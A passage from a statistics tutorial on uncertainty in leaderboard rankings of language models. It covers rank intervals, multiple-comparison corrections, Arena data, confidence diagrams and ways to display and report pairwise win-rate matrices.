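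The guarantee is weaker, though, because if each of five intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. The developer of B can use B's interval if B was the model of interest from the start, but a journalist who writes about whichever model ranked first needs the correction for all pairs.

### Testing the ratings instead of the cells

Tests of the gaps between Bradley–Terry ratings resolve more pairs than the intervals so far, which come from individual cells, because the ratings are more precise. Relative to their average, the five models have ratings of about 59, 32, 10, −27 and −75, and each gap has a standard error of about 16 points. After Holm's correction over all ten gaps, only three pairs remain unresolved: A and B, B and C, and C and D.

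| Model | Cells, all pairs | Cells, one model at a time | Ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| D | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 4 |
| E | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 5 |

E is now last, and only A or B can be first. The ratings also can't form a cycle. But if one rating per model fits the battles poorly, the intervals apply only to the order of the best-fitting ratings, and that order may contradict some cells of the matrix.

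### Arena's approximate ranking

In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS described a ranking that accounts for uncertainty in the ratings. The method first builds a confidence set of all the combinations of ratings compatible with the votes at the 95% level. A model's approximate rank is then one plus the number of models whose lowest rating in the set is above this model's highest.

This is the best rank from the counting rule, so the guarantee is one-sided. With a probability of at least 95%, no model's approximate rank is worse than its true rank, but a model can easily rank too high. If the rule used the cell results from the invented example, A, B and C would all rank first, D second and E fourth. LMSYS points out that swapping the highest and lowest ratings gives the opposite guarantee, that no model ranks too high.

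If the estimated ratings of M models have normally distributed errors, the sum of their squared standardised errors, adjusted for covariance, follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The confidence set contains every combination of ratings for which this sum is below the distribution's 95th percentile. Within the set, each model's rating can differ from its estimate by up to the square root of that percentile times its standard error.

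For 50 models, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution is 66.3, so each interval extends 8.1 standard errors to either side. An ordinary interval extends 1.96, and one with a Bonferroni correction for 50 ratings extends 3.3. The chi-squared set is so wide because it covers every weighted sum of the ratings at once, while a ranking requires only the differences between pairs.

LMSYS wrote that a correction for multiple comparisons is "technically required" for the ranking, since a rank depends on all the ratings together. The correction made the intervals much more conservative, so LMSYS reported intervals both with and without the correction.

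### Raw rank and rank spread

The rank spread that Arena now shows beside each model's raw rank has two ends:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose interval lies entirely above its own

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above its own lower end

A model's best rank is the one it would hold if its true rating were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is the one it would hold in the reverse case. Unlike the approximate ranking of 2024, the spread between the two shows how low a model might rank as well as how high.

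The spread uses each model's ordinary 95% interval, with no correction for the number of models. With 45 models, about two intervals would miss the true rating on average. Many of these misses wouldn't change a rank, and requiring that two intervals don't overlap is stricter than an ordinary test of the difference between the ratings, but neither fact guarantees 95% coverage for the ranks.

Even without a correction, the spreads can be very wide. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's spread ran from rank 1 to rank 29. The top five models' spreads covered 27 ranks on average.

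### Forty-five Arena models

To see how much a formal guarantee would change, Neuhof and Benjamini applied their procedure to the public set of about 140,000 Arena votes from 2025. They kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles and tested the gaps between their Bradley–Terry ratings, including the covariance. These are the top eight models and two from further down:

| Model | Rating | Rank spread | Holm interval |
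|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,126 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 1,083 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1,081 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 1,078 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 1,077 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Grok 3 (preview) | 1,074 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | 1,070 | 2 to 8 | 2 to 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,064 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,030 | 10 to 19 | 9 to 20 |
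| Magistral Medium | 891 | 43 to 45 | 44 to 45 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly first. The next seven models share ranks 2 to 8, and any of the first six could be second. Their ratings span 19 points, so the highest-rated of the seven would win about 53% of its battles against the lowest-rated.

The Holm intervals match the rank spreads for 23 of the 45 models. They are wider for 21 models and narrower for one, Magistral Medium. The largest change is for Claude Sonnet 4, whose interval widens from 27–32 to 25–35. Arena's simpler rule therefore gives nearly the same intervals at the top of this list, but overstates how precisely the votes determine ranks in the middle.

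For example, GPT-4.1's best rank is 10 under Arena's rule but 9 with Holm's correction. A Qwen3 model's interval starts one point above the end of GPT-4.1's, so Arena's rule counts the Qwen3 model as better. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the one-sided p-value for that lead is about 0.0015. Eight other models have already tested as significantly better than GPT-4.1, which leaves 36 tests and a Holm cutoff of 0.0007, so the Qwen3 model's lead is not significant.

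For Magistral Medium, by contrast, the cutoff rises to 0.0125, because forty-two models clearly beat it and only two tests remain. At that cutoff, Mistral Small 3.1 also beats it, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.0075, even though their intervals overlap.

### Why the bootstrap fails when models tie

A simpler way to get rank intervals is to bootstrap the ranks, which means resampling the data thousands of times, ranking the models each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini found that these intervals miss the true rank far too often when some models are equally good.

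Models that tie share a set of true ranks. Suppose A is the best of five models, B and C are equally good, and D and E are worse. B and C then each hold both ranks 2 and 3, so an interval for either model's rank has to contain both.

The simulations used 10 or 30 models. To create ties, the researchers replaced the true scores of some models with their average. This is how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true ranks:

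| Method | Some models tie | No ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 66.1% | 98.4% |
| Holm | 98.4% | 99.9% |

The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed scores as the true ones. Suppose ten models are equally good, but one scored low in the original data by chance. Each resample adds new noise to that low score, so the model rarely ranks first, and its rank interval may stop at 3 or 4 when it should include 1. A pairwise test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the gap between two models is larger than chance would explain.

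Exact ties are rare among real models, but near ties are common at the top of a leaderboard and behave much like exact ties when data are limited. The Holm intervals have coverage of over 98%, so they are somewhat wider than necessary.

### Ranks on a new task

More data narrow a model's rank interval on a task already in the benchmark, but they don't show how the model would rank on a new task, where its strengths may count for less. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also compute prediction intervals for its rank on a new task, assuming that the task comes from the same distribution as those in the benchmark.

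This method was tested on 15 language models and 57 MMLU subjects. In high school macroeconomics, the rank intervals formed several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, they overlapped almost completely, so the order of the models was not meaningful.

To predict a model's rank on a new subject, they took its rank intervals for 47 subjects and sorted the lower and upper ends separately. The predicted interval runs from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 12th-largest upper end. It contains the true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time, which is a weak guarantee. A stronger guarantee would need ends nearer the extremes, and the interval would soon include most ranks.

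### Drawing only the established order

Two models' rank intervals can overlap even when the tests find a significant difference between them. In the Arena data, o3's rank interval is 2 to 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's is 4 to 8. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, as these do. But the confidence intervals around the two ratings don't overlap, and o3 is significantly better under both Arena's rule and Holm's correction.

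A confidence diagram avoids this mistake by showing the significant results. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) draw one point per model and an arrow from a better model to a worse one only if the data establish that order. They leave out arrows that follow from others. If A beats C and C beats E, they draw no arrow from A to E, because the path through C already shows that A beats E.

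For the cell results in the invented example, the diagram has A, B and C in an upper row and D and E in a lower one. Arrows run from A to D and from A, B and C to E. The other pairs have no arrows because the data don't establish their order.

Every complete ranking that agrees with all the arrows remains possible. This diagram allows 18 of the 120 possible orders of five models, while the five rank intervals allow 20. One of the two extra orders is B, D, A, C, E. It keeps every model within its rank interval but puts D above A, which the diagram rules out.

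The ratings resolve more pairs and give a taller diagram. A points to C and D, B points to D, and C and D both point to E. The diagram omits the arrows from A and B to E because other paths imply them. Only five complete orders are consistent with these arrows, and E is last in all of them.

With a correction for all pairs, the true ranking has at least a 95% chance of being among the orders consistent with the diagram. Wang and colleagues find the arrows with a stepwise bootstrap of the largest statistic. They also let each model's rating vary with the prompt, so an arrow means one model is better on every prompt in a field such as medicine. A model that wins on most prompts may therefore still get no arrow.

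Their guarantee assumes that the pairs compared were chosen at random, that each pair has a similar number of battles, and that ratings change smoothly from one prompt to the next. Arena's uneven battle counts don't fit the second assumption. The diagram itself works with any valid set of pairwise tests, though it would be hard to read for hundreds of models.

### Ranks that depend on the prompt

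Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, compute rank intervals for a particular kind of prompt. Each model's rating is a starting value plus an effect for each feature of the prompt:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's describe the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. For a given prompt, the method estimates the rating gaps, computes confidence intervals that hold for all the gaps together, and applies the counting rule.

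One test used five older models and a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, with prompt length as the only feature. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These are some of the 95% rank intervals, which hold for all five models at once at a given length:

| Tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2.1 | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 5 |
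| 131 to 240 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| 470 to 974 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Over 1,127 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The ranking is almost complete for short prompts and disappears for long ones. The formula fits each model's rating as a straight line in prompt length, so any error in the slope causes an error in the rating that grows in proportion to length. No two slopes differed significantly, so any order of the models is possible for long enough prompts. The lack of a ranking is therefore not evidence that Vicuna-7B, a small open model, is as good as GPT-4 on long prompts.

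A second test covered ten models and ten kinds of prompt in the larger Arena dataset. An overall ranking would be a poor guide to Grok-4 or Qwen-Max, because their ranks depended heavily on the kind of prompt. Grok-4 ranked first for prompts that combine creative writing with related tags, with an interval containing only rank 1, and last for complex coding prompts, with an interval containing only rank 10. Qwen-Max's intervals were 4 to 10 for the creative prompts and 1 to 3 for the coding prompts.

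The confidence level applies to each interval separately, for one model and one kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues print 100 of these intervals for prompts with a single tag, so up to five could be wrong on average, and the most striking results most need a correction for multiple comparisons. The method also assumes that the effects of tags are additive. It predicts ranks for prompts with one tag partly from prompts with several, so the predictions will be wrong if two tags together change the ranking in a way that neither does alone.

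### Borrowing votes from other tasks

Ranking models separately for each task leaves too few votes for each ranking. *Low Rank for Rank* addresses this by assuming that a few shared abilities, such as reasoning or following instructions, explain performance on all tasks, with weights that differ by task. The table of ratings by task and model then has low matrix rank, meaning it contains few independent patterns. As a result, votes on one task also provide information about the others.

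The study tested this on 81,150 Arena votes covering 30 models and ten tasks, with three shared abilities. One question was whether the votes could establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged to the top ten in mathematics:

| Share of votes used | Established, shared abilities | Established, separate ratings | Average interval width, shared | Average interval width, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% of trials | 0% | 15.9 | 21.6 |
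| 50% | 52% | 32% | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.4 | 6.1 |

Sharing helped most when votes were scarce. With all the votes, separate ratings gave a narrower interval for mathematics than sharing did. Sharing still helped with the harder question of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten in each of the ten tasks, using intervals valid for all ten together. With all the votes, sharing settled 87% of cases, compared with 61% for separate ratings.

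The study had no independent record of the true ranks, so it treated separate ratings fitted to all the votes as the truth. This may favour the separate method when both methods use all the data. The theory behind the intervals assumes that every task and pair has a roughly similar chance of being chosen and that the analyst knows those chances, but Arena hasn't published them for its public votes. If a task needs an ability that the others don't, sharing information across tasks could also pull its ranking toward the wrong order.

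### Adding a judge's predictions to human votes

Another way to narrow the intervals is to have a language model judge responses to prompts that no person has voted on. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proposes PP-Rank, which does this and uses the human votes to correct the judge's bias.

For a single pair with randomly chosen prompts, the idea reduces to a short formula:

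estimate = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on all prompts − judge's win rate on the voted prompts)

Suppose people voted on 200 prompts and preferred A on 54% of them. The judge prefers A on 60% of those 200 prompts, but on only 58% of 10,000 others. The voted prompts therefore seem to suit A slightly better than the others do, so the formula lowers A's win rate. A constant judge bias toward A doesn't affect the result, because it appears in both of the judge's win rates and cancels.

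The best weight λ depends on how well the judge predicts the human votes. If the judge and the votes agree on 80% of prompts, the best weight is about 0.6 and the estimate is 52.8%. Its standard error is 2.8 points instead of 3.5, about what 300 human votes would give. If the judge's choices are unrelated to the votes, the best weight is zero and the formula returns the human win rate.

PP-Rank does this for all pairs together, with a separate weight for each pair, and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the result. It also weights the votes as LMSYS does, so it remains valid when the site uses earlier votes to decide which models to show. With enough data, using the judge makes the ratings at least as precise overall as ratings from human votes alone. In simulations, PP-Rank reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision, because the site could show expensive models less often.

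However, the site must keep collecting votes on every pair. The paper proves that if a pair's chance of being chosen falls to zero, the usual precision can't be reached for that pair unless the judge is perfect. PP-Rank therefore requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of being chosen throughout. Arena's full leaderboard doesn't meet this requirement, because the site retires old models before many of their successors arrive. The guarantee could apply only to a group of models that were all available over the same period.

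## How should a pairwise matrix be drawn and reported?

With the same numbers, the matrix of the five invented models can make A look dominant, level with B or behind B, depending on the order of its rows, its colours and what it leaves out.

### Order, colour and numbers

Most matrices list the models from best to worst, which puts the high win rates above the diagonal. Part of that pattern comes from the sorting. If you sorted five equally strong models by rating after 200 battles per pair, about seven of the ten cells above the diagonal would still exceed 50%. The caption should therefore name the sorting rule. Alphabetical order avoids suggesting a ranking, but it makes real patterns hard to see.

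Win rates need a diverging colour scale, with one colour above 50%, another below it and a neutral shade at 50%. On a scale that only runs from light to dark, 45% and 55% look almost the same, even though a different model wins in each case. Plotting software often puts the midpoint of the scale at the middle of the data's range. In the upper half of the invented matrix, which runs from 53% to 69%, that would be 61%. A's win over D would look neutral, and A's 54% against B would look like a loss. In a score-difference matrix, the neutral shade belongs at zero.

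If the colour scale runs from 0% to 100%, most close pairs look alike. If its limits are taken from the data, noise can look like large differences. For example, 20 equal models with 200 battles per pair would typically produce win rates from about 40% to 60%, which would fill the whole scale. Fixed limits of 25% and 75% suit closely matched models, if the caption explains that cells beyond a limit get that limit's colour. Matrices that readers will compare need the same limits.

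The diagonal should be blank or grey. *SocialGrid* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play a game of hidden impostors, sets it to 50%, which a reader could mistake for a measurement. If two copies of a model were actually compared, the result is worth printing, because a win rate far from 50% for the copy shown on the left would reveal that the judge favours that position.

Whole percentages are precise enough for most cells. Rounding moves a win rate by at most half a percentage point, and the standard error doesn't fall that low until a pair has about 10,000 battles. But rounding the two halves of the table separately can produce pairs that add up to 101%, as when 57.5% and 42.5% become 58% and 43%.

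A matrix should show the count for each pair, even if the caption gives the total. Han and Kim started from a public release of 135,634 Arena battles. They left out ties, longer conversations and very long texts, which reduced this to 65,636, and the 33 pairs they selected had between 111 and 183 battles each. If they had kept only English prompts, just three pairs would have had at least 100.

A matrix should mark pairs whose difference is not statistically significant, for example with hatching or grey type, but still show their win rates. If it shows only significant cells, readers see only the estimates most likely to be exaggerated. Pairs that were never compared need a different mark, because readers could mistake a blank cell for a tie.

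### P-value heatmaps and stars

Some researchers colour the cells by p-value instead of win rate. A p-value depends on the number of battles as well as the size of the difference, so the colours don't show how much better one model is. A model that wins 60 of 100 battles and one that wins 5,100 of 10,000 both get a p-value of 0.046. Their cells would have the same colour, although the first model wins 60% of the time and the second 51%. The colour also doesn't show which model won, because the p-value for A against E is the same as for E against A.

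Calvo and Santafé (2015), in *scmamp*, give a real example with five older classification algorithms tested on 30 datasets. C4.5's average accuracy is 5.1 points higher than CN2's, with a corrected p-value of 0.038. CN2's average is 4.9 points higher than a nearest-neighbour algorithm's, but the corrected p-value is 1.000. The test compares the algorithms' ranks on each dataset, so a few large wins can raise an average without affecting the p-value much.

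Their table also prints two very small p-values as 0.000 instead of the correct "below 0.001". A colour scale that changes evenly from 0 to 1 has a similar problem, because most of its range is used to distinguish non-significant p-values from one another, while 0.04 and 0.0004 look identical.

One, two or three stars beside a number usually mean a p-value below 0.05, 0.01 or 0.001, respectively. A model that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons and one that wins 5,300 of 10,000 would both get three stars, though their win rates are 60% and 53%. Stars do little harm beside a win rate and the number of comparisons, but readers can't recover either from the stars alone.

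### Other ways to show the pairs

| Display | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates in one half, counts in the other | Size of each difference, amount of data | Uncertainty, unless the reader calculates it |
| Win rates in one half, intervals in the other | Size and uncertainty | Number of battles |
| Plot of standard error against difference | Size, precision and significance of every pair | Names of the models, unless labelled |
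| Letter groupings | Unresolved pairs, in one column | Size of differences, near misses |
| Critical difference diagram | Average ranks and unresolved pairs | Size of score differences |

One half of a win-rate matrix repeats the other, so the second half can show the number of comparisons or the intervals instead. Showing the number of comparisons is better when it varies between pairs, because readers can then run their own tests. If it is the same for every pair, the caption can give it and leave room for intervals. The R package emmeans prints p-values above the diagonal, differences below it and each group's average on it. A win-rate matrix could show each model's Bradley–Terry rating on the diagonal.

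Ninety models make 4,005 pairs, too many for a readable table. Wang draws one point per pair, with the difference between the two models on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis. The p-value depends only on z, the difference divided by its standard error, so all points with the same p-value lie on a straight line through the origin. Points to the right of the line for 0.05 are significant at that level, and a second line can show the cutoff after a Bonferroni correction.

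The plot also shows whether a benchmark produces significant results more often than chance would. Wang plotted pairs of models that differed only in the random seed used in training. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of the points would lie beyond the line for 0.05. The share was higher on one question-answering benchmark and lower on HellaSwag. The plot would add little for the five invented models, because equal counts give all ten pairs nearly the same standard error.

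A list of ratings with one error bar per model takes less space than any of these, but it can't show how precise each comparison is. Wang gives the example of a baseline and two models that are similar to each other but very different from the baseline. On shared questions, the difference between the similar models has a much smaller standard error than either one's difference from the baseline, so a single error bar per model can't represent both standard errors.

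### Letter groupings

In a letter grouping, two models share a letter if the test found no significant difference between them. With Holm's correction, the five invented models get these letters:

| Model | Letters |
|---|---|
| A | a |
| B | a, b |
| C | a, b |
| D | b, c |
| E | c |

A and D share no letter, so they differ significantly. B shares one letter with A and another with D, so it is not significantly different from either.

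Older textbooks underlined groups of averages instead, which fails when some averages are much less certain than others. emmeans' *Re-engineering CLDs* shows this with simulated data for seven treatments. Treatment F has an average of 16.6 from only two observations, A has 16.4 from 19, and G has 15.3 from 14. A and G differ significantly, but F's average is so uncertain that it doesn't differ significantly from either. A line joining F to G would also pass under A, wrongly grouping A with G. Letters can handle this case, but they make F look similar to almost every other treatment. On a leaderboard, a new model with few votes would likewise look similar to almost every other model.

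Readers also tend to think a shared letter means that two averages are equal. *A5. Compact Letter Display (CLD)*, a tutorial, relays statistician Hans-Peter Piepho's advice that the caption should say only that averages with no letter in common differ significantly. It also reports that Russell Lenth, who maintains emmeans, objects to the letters because they treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposites and hide the size of every difference.

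emmeans offers two alternatives that use letters for positive findings. In one, treatments share a symbol if they differ significantly. In the other, they share one if they pass an equivalence test. The second version still needs care. With a margin of 1.0 and no correction for multiple tests, it declared G equivalent to both D and E. The simulation had given G a true average of 16 and the other two 15, so both findings were false positives.

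### Critical difference diagrams

Janez Demšar introduced the critical difference diagram in 2006 for comparing several methods on many datasets. It takes four steps:

1. Rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best.
2. Average each method's ranks.
3. Run an omnibus test on the ranks.
4. Place the methods on a line by average rank, and join those that don't differ significantly with a bar.

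In the original version, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

critical difference = q × √(K(K + 1) / 6N)

for K methods and N datasets, where q is a cutoff that grows with K. This is the Nemenyi test. For the five algorithms in Calvo and Santafé's example, the critical difference is 1.13 ranks and four of the ten pairs exceed it. A more powerful correction applied to the same ranks finds eight significant pairs, so the diagram joins many methods that another test would separate.

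The diagram needs a score for every method on every dataset. It therefore works for language models that have all been evaluated on the same benchmarks, but not for a matrix of separate battles.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose X beats Y on six of ten benchmarks and loses on the other four, so X has an average rank of 1.4 and Y has 1.6. If Z is added and finishes last on those six and between Y and X on the other four, Y's average stays at 1.6 but X's worsens to 1.8. This puts Y ahead of X, although neither method's scores have changed.

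Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, found such reversals in published results for time series classifiers tested on 108 datasets. They used a newer version of the diagram that replaces the Nemenyi test with Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction. A Wilcoxon test compares two methods by the direction and relative size of their differences on each dataset. In one diagram, the classifier DrCIF ranked below InceptionTime, but the difference was not significant. After the researchers replaced a weaker relative of InceptionTime with a weaker relative of DrCIF, DrCIF ranked higher and the difference was significant.

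The Wilcoxon p-value for the pair was the same in both diagrams. The average ranks changed because a method usually beats a weaker variant of itself. The result of the significance test changed because Holm's cutoff for a pair depends on the p-values of all the other pairs.

A larger test compared four methods alongside every possible set of four others from the remaining 19, which made 3,876 comparisons. The significant pairs among the original four methods formed four different patterns, which appeared in 123, 680, 1,197 and 1,876 of the comparisons. An author could get a preferred pattern by choosing the extra methods for that purpose, or by accident.

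### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a Multiple Comparison Matrix instead. Each cell compares the row method with the column method using three results: the average difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses across datasets, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Colour shows the average difference, red if the row method is better and blue if it is worse. Bold type marks p-values below 0.05. If each of the 1,000 questions shared by A and B is treated as a dataset, their cell would contain 2.0 points, 60/900/40 and 0.046.

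Adding another method doesn't change the existing cells. It also doesn't change the relative order of existing rows, because they are ordered by average score. A matrix of battles can't be fully stable in this way, because a model's average win rate and Bradley–Terry rating both depend on its opponents.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues deliberately omit the correction. They argue that the same evidence about a pair of methods should lead to the same conclusion, however many other methods a study includes. Correction also lets researchers add methods until their own is "not significantly worse" than the best. And they consider it infeasible to count every variant that researchers tried and discarded, as a proper correction would require. They recommend reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of scores differ, not as a prediction for new datasets. Researchers often choose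 methods because of their good results on a benchmark, so its datasets can't serve as a fresh sample.

In the invented matrix, adding three models would lower the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.0018, so A's win over D, with a p-value of 0.0019, would no longer be significant.

But without a correction, about 13 of the 253 pairs in a matrix of 23 equal methods would appear in bold by chance. In the paper's example with five methods, eight of the ten pairs are in bold, and Holm's correction would keep six. The discarded variants are a reason to correct for more tests rather than to skip the correction. If authors treat "not significantly worse" as evidence that their method is equally good, an equivalence test is a better remedy than leaving out the correction, because adding methods doesn't make the test easier to pass.

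A matrix can meet both concerns by giving the win rate, count and unadjusted p-value for each pair, and using bold for pairs that remain significant after a correction for a stated family. Readers can compare the numbers between studies because adding a model doesn't change them, though it may change which pairs are bold.

The caption also has to name the test settings, because defaults differ between software packages. aeon's *create_multi_comparison_matrix*, which draws the same kind of matrix, applies Holm's correction by default, although its list of parameters gives the default as no correction. It also uses a one-sided test by default, whereas the original uses a two-sided one. In the invented example, D's 56% against E has a two-sided p-value of 0.090 and a one-sided p-value of 0.045, so without correction, switching to a one-sided test could be enough to put the cell in bold.

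### Published matrices from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on idioms, metaphors and proverbs in Moroccan Arabic. In one task, 16 models chose between a literal English translation and one that conveyed the intended meaning. The heatmaps for this task show the results of McNemar tests on all 120 pairs, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Red means the model on the vertical axis was more accurate, blue means it was less accurate, and a slash marks a pair with no significant difference.

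The matrix shows which differences are significant and which model each one favours, but not that most of the models did worse than guessing, which would score 50%. On expressions without context, only GPT-4.1 (60.8%) and AceGPT-7B (50.1%) scored above 50%, and one model scored 3.8%. A red cell may therefore compare two models that both scored below 50%. According to the appendix, the three closed models outperformed the open ones, but without context, five open models scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

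The heatmap for expressions in context has more significant cells than the one without context. The larger sample, 1,801 items instead of 423, is a likelier explanation than R'baiti and colleagues' interpretation that context separates the models better. If two models disagree on half of the items, a difference must be about 6.7 points to be significant with 423 items, but only 3.3 with 1,801, before correction for multiple comparisons. The models' scores were also slightly closer together with context, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points instead of 12.7. The count of 1,801 overstates the amount of data, because many of the sentences are variants built around the same expression.

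Their heatmaps for translation quality are more informative. There, darker colours mean a larger average difference in rating, and slashes again mark non-significant pairs.

Readers of the win-rate and count panels from MPI-SWS have to do the significance testing themselves. They can multiply a pair's win rate by its count to get the number of wins, apart from rounding, and use the wins and counts to compute intervals, apply any correction for multiple comparisons and fit Bradley–Terry ratings. The panels don't show how often two models tied. They also don't show how many votes came from the same person, so readers can't correct for clusters of votes.

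The heatmaps in *SocialGrid* show win rates without counts. Its appendix gives 486 episodes across 30 matchups, or about 16 per matchup, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 12 points. *SocialGrid* still suggests that design and training can partly make up for size, based on single cells in which a smaller model beat a larger one. A model with a true win rate of 40% would win more than half of 16 episodes about one time in seven.

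Win rates also depend on roles, because impostors win more than 80% of games. If two equal models played 16 episodes and one was the impostor in ten of them, we would expect that model to win about 57% of the 16. A second heatmap shows impostors' win rates on a scale from grey to red, and nearly all of it is red, so the colour mostly shows the advantage of the role. Centring the scale on the average impostor's win rate would make the differences between models easier to see.

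*LM Fight Arena* (2025), in which six models play a fighting game, colours each cell by how much health the winner had left. The colour shows how close a fight was, but not whether the same model would win again. The overall win rates rise in steps of 20 points, as they would if each pair of models had one result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all five opponents, but if six equally good models fought once per pair, one of them would go undefeated 19% of the time.

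Repeating each match shows readers how consistent the results are. *The Token Games* (2026), a tournament of puzzle duels, ran every pairing three times. The result was the same all three times in 61% of pairings, and in 18% each model won at least once. If every duel were a coin flip with no draws, those figures would be 25% and 75%.

### The five models redrawn

The invented matrix can carry its own uncertainty if intervals replace the redundant half:

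| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 54.0% | 57.5% | **61.0%** | **69.0%** |
| B | 44–64% | – | 53.0% | 58.5% | **65.0%** |
| C | 48–67% | 43–63% | – | 55.5% | **62.0%** |
| D | 51–70% | 49–68% | 46–65% | – | 56.0% |
| E | 59–77% | 55–74% | 52–71% | 46–65% | – |

*Win rates of five models, with 200 decisive battles per pair and separate prompts for each pair. Cells above the diagonal give the row model's win rate against the column model, without ties. Cells below it give the interval for the same pair, from the point of view of the model listed higher. These are Wilson intervals with a Bonferroni correction, so all ten cover the true win rates together with about 95% confidence. Bold type marks pairs with a significant winner after Holm's correction for ten two-sided tests. For the other pairs, the data do not establish which model is better, or that the two are equal.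 Rows follow the Bradley–Terry ratings.*

The intervals and the bold type use the same overall error rate, so every pair whose interval excludes 50% is in bold. With ordinary 95% intervals, those for A against C and B against D would exclude 50% even though neither pair is in bold, and the caption would have to explain why. For real models, the caption would also name the judges, the source of the prompts, the dates and the share of ties.

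### Reporting checklist

- Define a win, and name the judges, the prompts and the dates.
- Give the number of decisive battles or shared questions for every pair after all exclusions, along with the share of ties.
- Print the win rate or score difference for every pair, including unresolved ones, and say which model it favours.
- Add an interval or standard error for every pair, and explain how it handles repeated voters or related questions.
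- Name the test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, the family of tests and the correction.
- Explain the row order, the colour midpoint and limits, the diagonal, empty cells and every mark.
- List the models and variants that were tested but left out.
- Publish the individual results and unadjusted p-values, so that readers can test the pair they care about.
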